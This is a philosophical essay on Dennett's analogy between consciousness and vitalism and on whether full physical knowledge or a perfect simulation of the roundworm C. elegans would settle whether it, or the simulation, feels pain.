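### The imaginary vitalist

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagines a vitalist talking to molecular biologists. The vitalist calls reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair the "easy" problems of life. He thinks they may take another century to solve but are easy compared with the really hard problem, life itself. He says he can imagine something that does all of these things without being alive. If the biologists told him how a cut closes, he would feel cheated, because an account of clotting would not answer his question about life.

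Dennett would tell this vitalist that his imagination has misfired, because anything that did all of those things would be alive. Chalmers had recently divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one, and Dennett's challenge to him goes roughly like this:

1. Someone could accept a full explanation of what living things do and still ask why all this activity comes with life.
2. That question rests on a mistake, because nothing about life is left to explain.
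3. The question of why the brain's activity comes with experience has the same form, and people support it with the same kind of imagining.
4. So unless someone can point to a relevant difference, the question about experience probably rests on a mistake too.

Chalmers accepts the second premise, so he has to find a difference between consciousness and life. But Dennett has only shifted the burden of proof, because two questions can have the same form even if only one of them is confused.

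Dennett's other example is closer to a mistake that scientists actually made. Brain researchers once tended to treat vision like television, as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain and only then did the brain begin to interpret it. But the analysis begins in the retina. A researcher who put off the problem of perception until he had explained the rest of vision would have misunderstood how vision works, and his separate problem would have disappeared as he explained the rest. Dennett thinks felt qualities are like this, and that researchers should break them into functional components from the start. However, analyzing what the eyes take in is plainly something the brain does, so it is no surprise that explaining what the brain does also explained that analysis.

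### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, argues that the vitalists' question about life differs from the question about experience. The vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do anything as remarkable as adapt or reproduce. This was a natural doubt when so little was known about biochemistry, and it mostly faded as explanations appeared. But someone can grant that the brain performs all of its functions and still ask why experience accompanies them.

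Chalmers also argues that our evidence for pain differs from the evidence vitalists had for a vital spirit. They believed in the spirit because they thought they needed it to explain what organisms do, so they had no reason to keep it once biologists had a better explanation. But pain is itself one of the things people want explained. He adds that we know about our own pain in a way we don't know about anyone else's, whereas we can tell whether other things are alive as well as we can tell whether we are.

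Dennett calls this reply "flatly mistaken". He thinks the functions are what make people wonder how consciousness could exist in a brain, whether they realise it or not. If experiences couldn't delight us, annoy us or remind us of things, he says, nothing would be left except a "weird conviction" that some indescribable residue remains.

Chalmers answers with an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour without its hue would perhaps not be worth calling a colour, but colours also have brightness and saturation. In the same way, pain might be impossible without its functions and still be more than them.

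Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, later compared consciousness to fame. Fame consists of what other people know and do, so a singer whom millions of people recognise and talk about is already famous. On Dennett's view, information in the brain likewise becomes conscious when enough of the brain has access to it, and the access doesn't cause some further condition called consciousness. Chalmers denies that pain is like fame in this respect.

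### Cuteness

Chalmers proposed that a theory of consciousness should treat experience as a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. Dennett parodies this with "cutism", the view that physicists should add cuteness to the list of fundamental features because some things are just plain cute and it is hard to say why. A cutist can also claim to imagine someone who functions exactly as if cute but isn't cute.

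Chalmers replies that there is little to explain about cuteness beyond how cute people look and behave, our experience of them, and our judgement that they are cute. If an account of their looks and behaviour seems to leave something out, the missing part is our experience, which he had already said was hard to explain.

Chalmers makes the same reply to Paul Churchland, who imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher arguing that physics could never explain light. This philosopher claims to conceive of a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers thinks this makes sense only if light travels as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing.

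This seems a good answer to the parody, but Dennett makes an awkward concession in giving it. He says that cutism is weaker than vitalism, because the vitalists' life-element was at least supposed to explain phenomena such as metabolism and self-repair. That is very close to how Chalmers describes the vitalists. They are not much like the vitalist at the start of Dennett's paper, who accepts every explanation and goes on asking.

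### What real vitalists doubted

Chalmers went further in 1997 and claimed that there had never been a hard problem of life, "even for vitalists". Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that Dennett's analogy does have merit and that scepticism is called for. Yet some of the history in Garrett's *Vitalism Versus Emergent Materialism* (2013) supports Chalmers, because Driesch's argument was entirely about what organisms do. Garrett explains that Driesch accepted that machines have purposes, since people build them for a purpose, but thought organisms were different because they build, maintain and reproduce themselves, and because some of them can restore a damaged part.

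Chemistry provides another example. Two centuries ago most scientists thought that only living tissue could produce organic compounds. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, describes how slowly they gave this up. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which is found in urine, in his laboratory. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius replied that urea must not be a fully organic compound. Others worried that Wöhler had obtained one of his ingredients from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Vitalists retreated to narrower claims, such as Louis Pasteur's view that fermentation needs living organisms. Pasteur's view turned out to be wrong too.

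LaPorte argues that everyone could see how an experiment might settle such claims. The vitalists asked whether known chemistry could produce a certain substance, not how any chemistry could ever do so. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would show why a brain process hurts.

The naturalist Nehemiah Grew may be an exception. According to Garrett's *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew (1641-1712)* (2003), he argued in 1701 that life itself is incorporeal, and that atoms of various shapes are not the proper subject for it. That sounds like a view about what matter can be, as well as what it can do. But Dennett's vitalist also accepts that matter performs all of life's functions, and it isn't clear that Grew would have. So Chalmers seems to be right about the best-known vitalists, although a few cases can't show that nobody ever asked Dennett's question.

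Some vitalists did raise a question like Chalmers's, but it was about experience. In a 1939 book defending vitalism, L. R. Wheeler used the existence of sensation and consciousness as one of his main arguments. John Searle has said of the puzzle about consciousness that "we've been in this situation before", and that learning more about mechanisms made the puzzle about life go away. LaPorte replies that vitalism was a collection of claims. Experiments could settle the ones about organic chemicals, embryos and special forces. But the claim that sensation belongs to an immaterial spirit is the present problem about consciousness, and no discovery about mechanisms has settled it. Chalmers says much the same about vitalists who were worried about experience.

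Garrett's chapter suggests a better version of the analogy, one that doesn't depend on any vitalist having asked about life itself. In the early twentieth century several writers argued that biology was autonomous because nobody could deduce it from physics. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy defined biology's autonomy this way in 1911. The biologist J. Arthur Thomson rejected mechanism in 1920 partly because he thought it had not yet answered a single biological question. J. S. Haldane held that nothing mechanical could explain how organisms maintain and regulate themselves, and D'Arcy Thompson replied that many machines oil themselves more when they run faster. Garrett finds it unclear what a failure of deduction shows about what exists, and thinks this is as much a problem for Chalmers as it was for Thomson. He expects current theories that the mind is irreducible to fare no better than vitalism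 did.

Doubts that science can fully explain consciousness resemble earlier doubts about life. Able people were confident that science would always leave something out of its account of life, but much of what they had in mind now has a chemical explanation. This history is a reason to be less confident that science will never fully explain pain.

But the history can't show they are wrong. Lovejoy was writing about "modes of action" of living matter, and Thomson was complaining about explanations that biologists hadn't found yet. Broad, in the same period, thought ignorance might explain a failure to deduce breathing but could not explain a failure to deduce a smell. To draw a conclusion about pain from the fate of vitalism, Dennett needs the further premise that pain, like life, is a matter of what something does. He believes this, but he can't get it from the analogy, because it is what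 the two sides disagree about.

### How life became less mysterious

Is life just a matter of what living things do? Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, thinks biologists have partly deflated the concept of life. They have theories of how organisms use energy to maintain themselves, and of how they develop, reproduce and evolve. These theories remove any large mystery that might lead someone to vitalism. But biologists don't need to decide which of these activities make up life, so a textbook can list them in an early chapter and move on.

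Godfrey-Smith describes life as something like a cluster, with metabolism as one main part and reproduction and evolution as the other. The two usually go together for good reasons. A metabolism that can copy itself provides many places where further improvements can evolve, and copying needs a supply of energy. But he thinks it is pointless to ask whether one of them is what life really is.

A virus, for example, reproduces and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and relies on the cell it infects. Once a biologist knows this, there doesn't seem to be a further fact about whether the virus is really alive. She can call it alive or not, as long as she makes clear how she is using the word.

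Most people would say a dry seed is alive even though it does almost nothing, so the concept of life has to cover what things can do as well as what they actually do. Chalmers allows for this when he says that being alive is roughly having certain capacities to adapt, reproduce and metabolise. Philosophers still disagree about functions and about how organisms hold themselves together, but these disagreements are about how to understand what living things do and how they came to do it. Hardly anyone thinks that two bodies could be alike in what they do, what they can do and their history while only one of them was alive.

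Noë, in *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World*, uses life as an analogy for consciousness in another way. He says that life is a process that the organism takes part in and that includes its surroundings, not a thing inside the organism. If experience is also a process of this kind, we shouldn't expect to find it in one spot in the brain. That would help explain where experience is, but it would leave open why the process feels like anything.

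Life was also easier to make seem ordinary because, by the time biologists did so, many people had stopped counting feeling as part of it. Godfrey-Smith notes that philosophers once thought of life as a bridge between mind and matter, as Aristotle did when he described different kinds of soul. Descartes gave a mechanical account of life and left the relation between mind and matter as a separate problem. Physicists did something similar when they explained heat without explaining why it feels warm. The biologists' success is therefore not much of a precedent for explaining feeling.

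### Whether "hurts" could go the same way

Godfrey-Smith says he wonders whether squid feel pain. Even if biologists found out everything a squid does when it is injured, including what each nerve cell does, the answer would not seem to be up to us. The injury either feels bad to the squid, perhaps only faintly, or it doesn't, and changing how we use a word wouldn't change how it feels. If "hurts" were like "alive", there would be nothing left to wonder about once biologists had those facts, and people could choose whether to call the squid's state pain.

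LaPorte draws a similar contrast. If the right chemicals in someone's gut break food down into substances the body can use, that person is digesting, and nobody could accept the chemistry and deny that. But suppose that, after a brain injury, the nerve activity that normally goes with pain gave a soldier the taste of beer. We would have to revise our list of which brain states go with which feelings, but not the laws of physics. The injury weakens the example, because a physicalist would expect brain damage to make a difference. The example still illustrates that we learn which feeling goes with which process by asking people, while we can work out what counts as digestion from the chemistry and the meaning of the word.

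People with asymbolia recognise a pinprick as painful but don't seem to mind it. Whether they are "really" in pain could be partly a question about the word "pain", just as whether viruses are alive is partly a question about the word "alive". But even if we settled how to use the word "pain", we would still want to know what the pinprick feels like to them.

Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, thinks consciousness may seem harder to explain than life only because neuroscience is less advanced than biology. She imagines a "life-mysterian", who accepts what biologists say and still asks about "the aliveness of life". She suggests that this person seems unreasonable to us because we know enough biology to see roughly where an explanation of life would fit. We know far less about the brain, so an identity between pain and a brain process might be true and still seem strange until neuroscientists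 have learned more. Hardcastle is a committed materialist, and she admits she can say nothing to convince someone who isn't.

She may be right, but the record so far gives her only limited support. The doubts about life shrank as biologists explained more of what organisms do. Physiologists have also explained a good deal of what pain does, but people seem about as puzzled as before about why it hurts. Neuroscience is still much less complete than biochemistry, though, so the comparison may be premature.

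Godfrey-Smith explains why people might be wrong about pain in particular, which Dennett's analogy does not. He borrows Thomas Nagel's distinction between two ways of imagining. We imagine a brain by imagining what it would look like, and a pain by imagining having it. Because these are separate acts, we can always do one without the other, so the pain and the brain would seem separable even if the pain were a process in the brain. This would also explain why the puzzle about life faded and the puzzle about pain didn't, since we can picture both growth and healing and the cells that carry them out from the outside.

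Godfrey-Smith adds that we picture the brain badly. Leibniz asked his readers to imagine walking into a thinking machine as if it were a mill, where they would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill. Water molecules hit each large molecule trillions of times a second, and cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Godfrey-Smith thinks that knowing this should make us less trusting of our intuitions about what such processes can produce.

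Chalmers could reply that a storm of molecules is still only matter in motion, and that describing the motion more accurately does not help explain the feeling. Godfrey-Smith's point about imagination is harder for him to dismiss. If it is right, pain would seem to be something more than matter in motion whether or not it was, so seeming that way is poor evidence that it is.

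## What a complete physical account would settle about a system's experience

Biologists are far from knowing everything that happens inside an injured squid, but they have got much further with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers have named every one. The worm backs away when touched with a hot wire. It can also learn to avoid chemicals and temperatures it has met along with something harmful.

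Suppose biologists knew every physical fact about one of these worms and had built a perfect computer simulation of it. When they burn the worm, it backs away, and the simulated worm backs away from a simulated burn in exactly the same way. They would still have to work out whether the burn hurts the worm and whether the simulation feels anything.

### How far real simulations have got

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the worm's nervous system, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope pictures. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a signal onto another, and about 600 direct electrical connections. They pieced the map together from several animals. Later researchers found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to the next.

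The map doesn't show what the neurons do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons while recording from others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the map does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Some of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which no simulation had included by 2025.

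BAAIWorm, a 2024 simulation, models 136 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and simulated surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, but according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), the simulation still leaves out the other 166 neurons. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements well from the activity of some of its neurons, but each experiment behind the model recorded only a subset of them.

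Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. The imagined simulation is an emulation that reproduces every neuron and every drifting chemical at every moment. Perhaps nobody will ever build one, but imagining it helps separate ignorance about the worm's body from ignorance about what the worm feels.

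### What four theories would conclude

An identity theorist, who thinks sensations are brain processes, would look through the account of the worm for N, the process that is pain in human beings. She probably wouldn't find it, because the worm has no cortex and many of its neurons pass on smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing impulses that human nerves use. So the worm would lack our kind of pain. But if pain is a different process in different animals, as Kim suggested for octopuses, the worm's pain could be somewhere in the account without anyone recognising it. The identity theorist needs a further premise, general enough to cover worms, about which processes are pains. The computer running the simulation has no nerve tissue, so N couldn't occur in it unless she described N so abstractly that a chip could undergo it, and then she would have become a functionalist.

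Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. For pain, that role includes being caused by damage to the body and causing withdrawal, a wish for it to stop, and more caution next time. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, compared mental states to the states of a computer program, which can run on many kinds of machine. A complete account of the worm would show whether anything in it fills the role of pain, but only once someone had said exactly what the role is. The worm withdraws and learns, but it presumably doesn't worry about the burn or make plans around it. Whether functionalists conclude that the worm is in pain will depend on whether they think withdrawal and learning are enough.

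They also disagree about the simulation. *Computational functionalists* think the role is a computation, so anything that carries out the right computation has the mental state. If they are right, the simulation feels whatever the worm feels. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that a functionalist need not accept this. Digestion is a function of the gut but not a computation, and the same could be true of pain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that someone could reject computational functionalism and still think digital machines can be conscious, as long as their hardware has the right architecture. On that view, whether the simulation feels anything might depend on the computer running it.

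For a dualist, we can work out what the worm feels from the physical facts only if we also know the laws that link physical events to experiences. Chalmers has argued that, under these laws, a system's experience depends only on how the system is organised. He imagines giving someone a silicon backup for their brain, with the same organisation, and switching rapidly between the two. If silicon produced different experiences, the person's experience would alternate, perhaps between red and blue, and they would never notice or mention it. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. If he is right, the simulation feels what the worm feels, so a dualist and a computational functionalist can agree about every case while disagreeing about what experience is.

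Seth discusses a similar thought experiment, in which silicon parts gradually replace someone's brain cells. He cites Ned Block's reply that the thought experiment assumes what it needs to prove. If experience does depend on the material, it would change as the replacement went on, and Seth adds that the person might not notice. Godfrey-Smith objects to Chalmers's example of rapid switching between a brain and a backup because the backup could not do everything the brain does. A living neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same signal, and it is affected by small molecules, such as nitric oxide, that drift through the brain from blood vessels and other cells. Engineers build computer parts so that ordinary use changes them as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks the switch would change how the person thinks and behaves, at least in fine detail, and that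 it would be no surprise if their experience changed too. This is a good objection to Chalmers's example, though it leaves open whether those fine details matter to experience.

Illusionists think the complete account leaves out no felt qualities, because none exist. They would ask only whether the worm has a state with the right effects, such as one that takes over its behaviour until the heat stops. With 302 neurons, the worm is unlikely to represent its own states as having a private, indescribable quality, so it probably doesn't have the illusion that people have. Illusionists therefore need a further premise about whether an animal can suffer without that illusion. They will probably reach the same conclusion about the simulation as about the worm, unless they think the effects have to occur in a real body.

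### From staying alive to feeling

Some philosophers object that all this starts with the brain as a device for processing signals, when it should start with the fact that the worm is alive. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that an organism differs from a stone because its existence is always at risk. Seth quotes his remark that, for an organism, "to be going is its very existence". Jonas concluded that even the simplest organisms have some kind of inner life.

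Evan Thompson has developed this into a claim about the continuity of life and mind. As Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, quotes it, the claim is that "life and mind share a set of basic organizational principles". The argument from life to feeling has roughly four steps:

1. *Self-maintenance.* A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds them together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. It is close to the closure of constraints.
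2. *Needs.* A cell that stops making its parts will fall apart, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
3. *Valuing.* The cell detects some of these conditions and acts on the difference, moving towards the good ones and away from the bad.
4. *Feeling.* The good conditions feel pleasant to the cell and the bad ones feel unpleasant.

Dennett complained that autopoiesis told cell biologists nothing they didn't already know. Thompson (2011) answered in *Reply to Commentaries* that the older cell theory covers what organisms consist of (cells) and where cells come from (other cells), but does not explain what kind of organisation makes a cell an individual. Even if Dennett is right that autopoiesis adds nothing new, the first step could still be true, and the argument depends only on its truth.

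The bacterium *E. coli* is a good test case because it has no nerves and biologists understand its swimming very well. Receptors on its surface detect sugars and other chemicals, and proteins inside the cell carry the signal to the motors that turn its tails. Slow chemical changes in the receptors record conditions over the last few seconds. The bacterium swims straight on if conditions are getting better, and tumbles and sets off in a random new direction if they are getting worse.

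*E. coli* clearly maintains itself and has needs, and it also seems to pass the third step. Hinrichs and colleagues contrast it with a candle flame, which keeps itself burning but can't do anything different when the wax runs low. A thermostat, like *E. coli*, acts on a difference, but it doesn't fall apart if the room gets cold. But in 1969 Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food. It responds to whatever fits its receptors, which is usually but not always what it needs. That doesn't seem to undermine the third step, since people also respond to things that don't meet their needs, such as artificial sweeteners.

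The fourth step is much harder. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, admits a gap between responding differently to good and bad things and feeling them as pleasant or unpleasant. Nothing in the account of the receptors and motors suggests that the bacterium minds when the sugar runs out. Seth describes the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane sums up how the whole cell is doing and could be the physical basis of feeling. But the voltage could also sum up the cell's condition without the cell feeling anything.

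This doesn't show that bacteria feel nothing. The account of N in a human brain has the same gap, yet people feel pain. Thompson concludes that the case for feeling in all living things is plausible but incomplete, and that the case for limiting it to animals is inconclusive too.

Godfrey-Smith thinks metabolism makes a bacterium a subject in a minimal sense, because the bacterium controls its own boundary, seeks some states and avoids others. He calls the view that all life has some experience "biopsychism" and doesn't entirely dismiss it, but he prefers to think that experience also requires richer sensing and action. He is most confident about animals with the kind of complex bodies and behaviour that appeared from about 540 million years ago, such as early fish and trilobites. The roundworm is a borderline case on this view, because it has a nervous system and can learn but has no legs,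 claws or eyes that form images.

### Whether the simulation would need to be alive

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, a term John Searle introduced for a slightly different view. Seth uses it to mean that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. If he is right, the worm might feel the burn, but a simulation on an ordinary computer could not.

Seth's positive argument begins with the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the outside world and the body, and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Predictions about the body serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure and temperature within safe limits, and Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. He adds that every cell also works to stay alive. For instance, a neuron may fire partly to stop harmful oxygen compounds from building up inside it. So he doubts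 that anyone can separate the brain's program from its hardware, as they can in a computer.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. Seth's argument also faces the difficulty with the bacterium. The need to keep blood pressure steady explains why an organism must treat some states as bad, but it is less clear why those states should feel bad.

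Seth's better-known argument is that simulating a thing usually doesn't produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer simulating rain. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the obvious reply, which is that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation carries it out. Computational functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition, and the two examples don't decide anything until we know which it is.

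Hinrichs and colleagues suggest another difference, which is that nothing is at stake for a simulation because it can be paused indefinitely and then resumed, whereas a living thing that stops will fall apart. Roundworms are a problem for this argument, since laboratories routinely freeze young worms in liquid nitrogen, keep them for years and thaw them out alive. A frozen worm does nothing to maintain itself, yet few people would infer that nothing was ever at stake for it.

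Godfrey-Smith gives the most careful version of the view. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he denied in a March 2026 article that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. He thinks that what a brain does depends on what it is made of. On this view, the computer predicts the worm's metabolism but doesn't metabolise anything, so it and the worm do different things even if its predictions never fail. In his earlier paper, he called this a kind of functionalism that includes much finer details than usual. He doesn't think a computer's memory or perception is fake, but he denies that sharing these broad abilities with animals is a reason to think it shares their experience.

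In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) reply to biological naturalists with a dilemma. Either living things can process information in ways that machines can't, or machines can process it in every way that living things can.

Surgeons could in principle replace an important part of someone's brain with a chip that does the same job, and the patient would go on describing their experiences exactly as before. A biological naturalist would have to say that the experiences might have gone. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support that claim, because every test of consciousness relies on what people say and do. They cite a real case in which researchers put electrodes in a blind patient's brain and the patient reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. The researchers could know what the patient saw only from those reports.

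If living things do have special abilities, biological naturalists have to say which ones and show that they matter to consciousness. One suggestion is that neurons vary continuously while digital computers work in steps, so a computer can't follow a chaotic system exactly. But the weather is chaotic too, and forecasters can still model how a hurricane forms and how big it gets. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody has yet found a feature that is both unique to living things and important for consciousness.

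The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because it shows that a claim is untestable, not that it is false. The opposite claim, that the patient with the chip still has experiences, rests on the same reports and is no easier to test. The second half is a reasonable demand, and some of Seth's other commentators have made similar ones. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner thinks most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

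Bishop and Nasuto have a more sweeping objection to computers. They argue that a chip's voltages merely change, and that these changes count as a computation only because someone has decided what the voltages stand for. They conclude that experience can't be a computation, because it can't depend on anyone's decision. Seth mentions Derek Shiller's related worry that if we can divide a bucket of water into parts however we like, its movements might briefly match the organisation of a brain. Functionalists usually answer that only real causes and effects count. In the computer that simulates the worm, a change in the part that represents one neuron causes changes in the parts that represent others, whatever anyone thinks the voltages mean. This answers the worry about the bucket fairly well. It may not satisfy Bishop and Nasuto, who think that physical facts alone don't determine how to divide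 a mechanism into computational states.

The two camps may be closer than they sound. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that biological naturalism can itself be a form of functionalism, one concerned with the functions of organisms, which some other material might be able to perform. Seth agrees that life need not be based on carbon, and thinks a machine that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto also leave room for artificial consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the dispute over today's AI systems is mainly about what consciousness is, not about how the systems work. Likewise, Seth and a computational functionalist could agree about every event in the simulation of the worm and still disagree about whether it felt the burn.

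### If biology cannot be reduced

The earlier dispute about reduction might seem to help here. If physics can fully explain computers but not living things, then living things have something that computers lack, and perhaps that is experience.

Biology might be irreducible for several reasons, but none of them shows, without another premise, that a machine can't have experiences. Fodor thought economics was irreducible because money takes so many physical forms, including records in a bank's computer. If pain is irreducible for the same reason, that makes it easier, if anything, to believe that a machine could feel it. If biology is irreducible because functions depend on evolutionary history, then a computer has no biological functions. But neither does Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, and one would still have to explain why feeling pain requires an evolutionary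 history. If Rosen had been right that no computer can fully model an organism, a perfect simulation of a worm would be impossible, but a machine might still have experiences without being a copy of any organism.

A successful reduction of biology wouldn't show that machines can feel. Seth thinks metabolism is ordinary chemistry, and he can accept that chemists will one day explain all of it while still denying that a computer has a metabolism. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that computational functionalism and biological naturalism could both be false, for example if experience depends on some physical property that isn't a computation and isn't confined to living things. Evidence against one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

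### Whether we could read experience off the facts

Two questions about the worm are easy to confuse. One is whether the physical facts fix what it feels, so that it could not have felt anything different unless those facts were different. The other is whether someone who knew all those facts could work out what it feels.

Whether the physical facts fix an experience is a separate question from whether anyone could predict the experience from them. Papineau thinks the physical facts fix every pain, but he doesn't expect anyone to deduce the pain from them. Broad thought people could, in practice, predict experiences that physics alone doesn't fix. His imagined archangel couldn't deduce the smell of ammonia from physics, but once he had smelled it and learned which events in the nose and brain go with it, he could reliably predict it in other people, even though the law connecting them was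 a brute fact.

The first question matters less than one might expect for judging whether a creature can suffer. Physicalists can agree with dualists who believe in laws linking brain and experience that, in our world, two physically identical worms would suffer alike. But nobody has to decide about two identical worms, and the agreement doesn't extend to the computer because it is not a physical duplicate of the worm.

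If we could deduce experience from physical facts, then with enough biology we could find out whether worms suffer. If we can't, then even with a complete physical account we would need a principle about which physical facts go with suffering. The evidence for that principle has to come mostly from human beings, who can tell us what they feel. Researchers can compare people who see a faint image with people who miss it, or dreaming with dreamless sleep, and look for differences in the brain. But these comparisons only identify a process in humans. To apply the result to a worm, researchers have to decide which features of the process matter, which is the problem Levine raised with his hydraulic aliens.

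More facts about behaviour help only a little. In 2016 Ghosh and colleagues put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which can dry them out, with the smell of food on the far side. Hungry worms were more willing to cross than well-fed ones, so the worm's avoidance of harm isn't a fixed reflex. People who think suffering is what lets an animal weigh one need against another will take this as some evidence that worms suffer, but people who think suffering requires a cortex will not. The two groups could still disagree even after observing all 302 of the worm's neurons as it crossed.

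That isn't a reason to assume worms feel nothing. Someone who is unsure which principle is right can still give each some weight, and can avoid burning worms when the experiment doesn't need it. The same reasoning applies to the simulation, but there is much less agreement about how much weight to give. Klatzmann and Doerig note that people often defend biological naturalism as a way to avoid crediting machines with feelings they don't have. They reply that crediting living things, such as early embryos, with feelings too readily also raises moral problems. Wrongly denying feelings to a simulation is risky too, because once a simulated burn exists, anyone can easily run it a million times.
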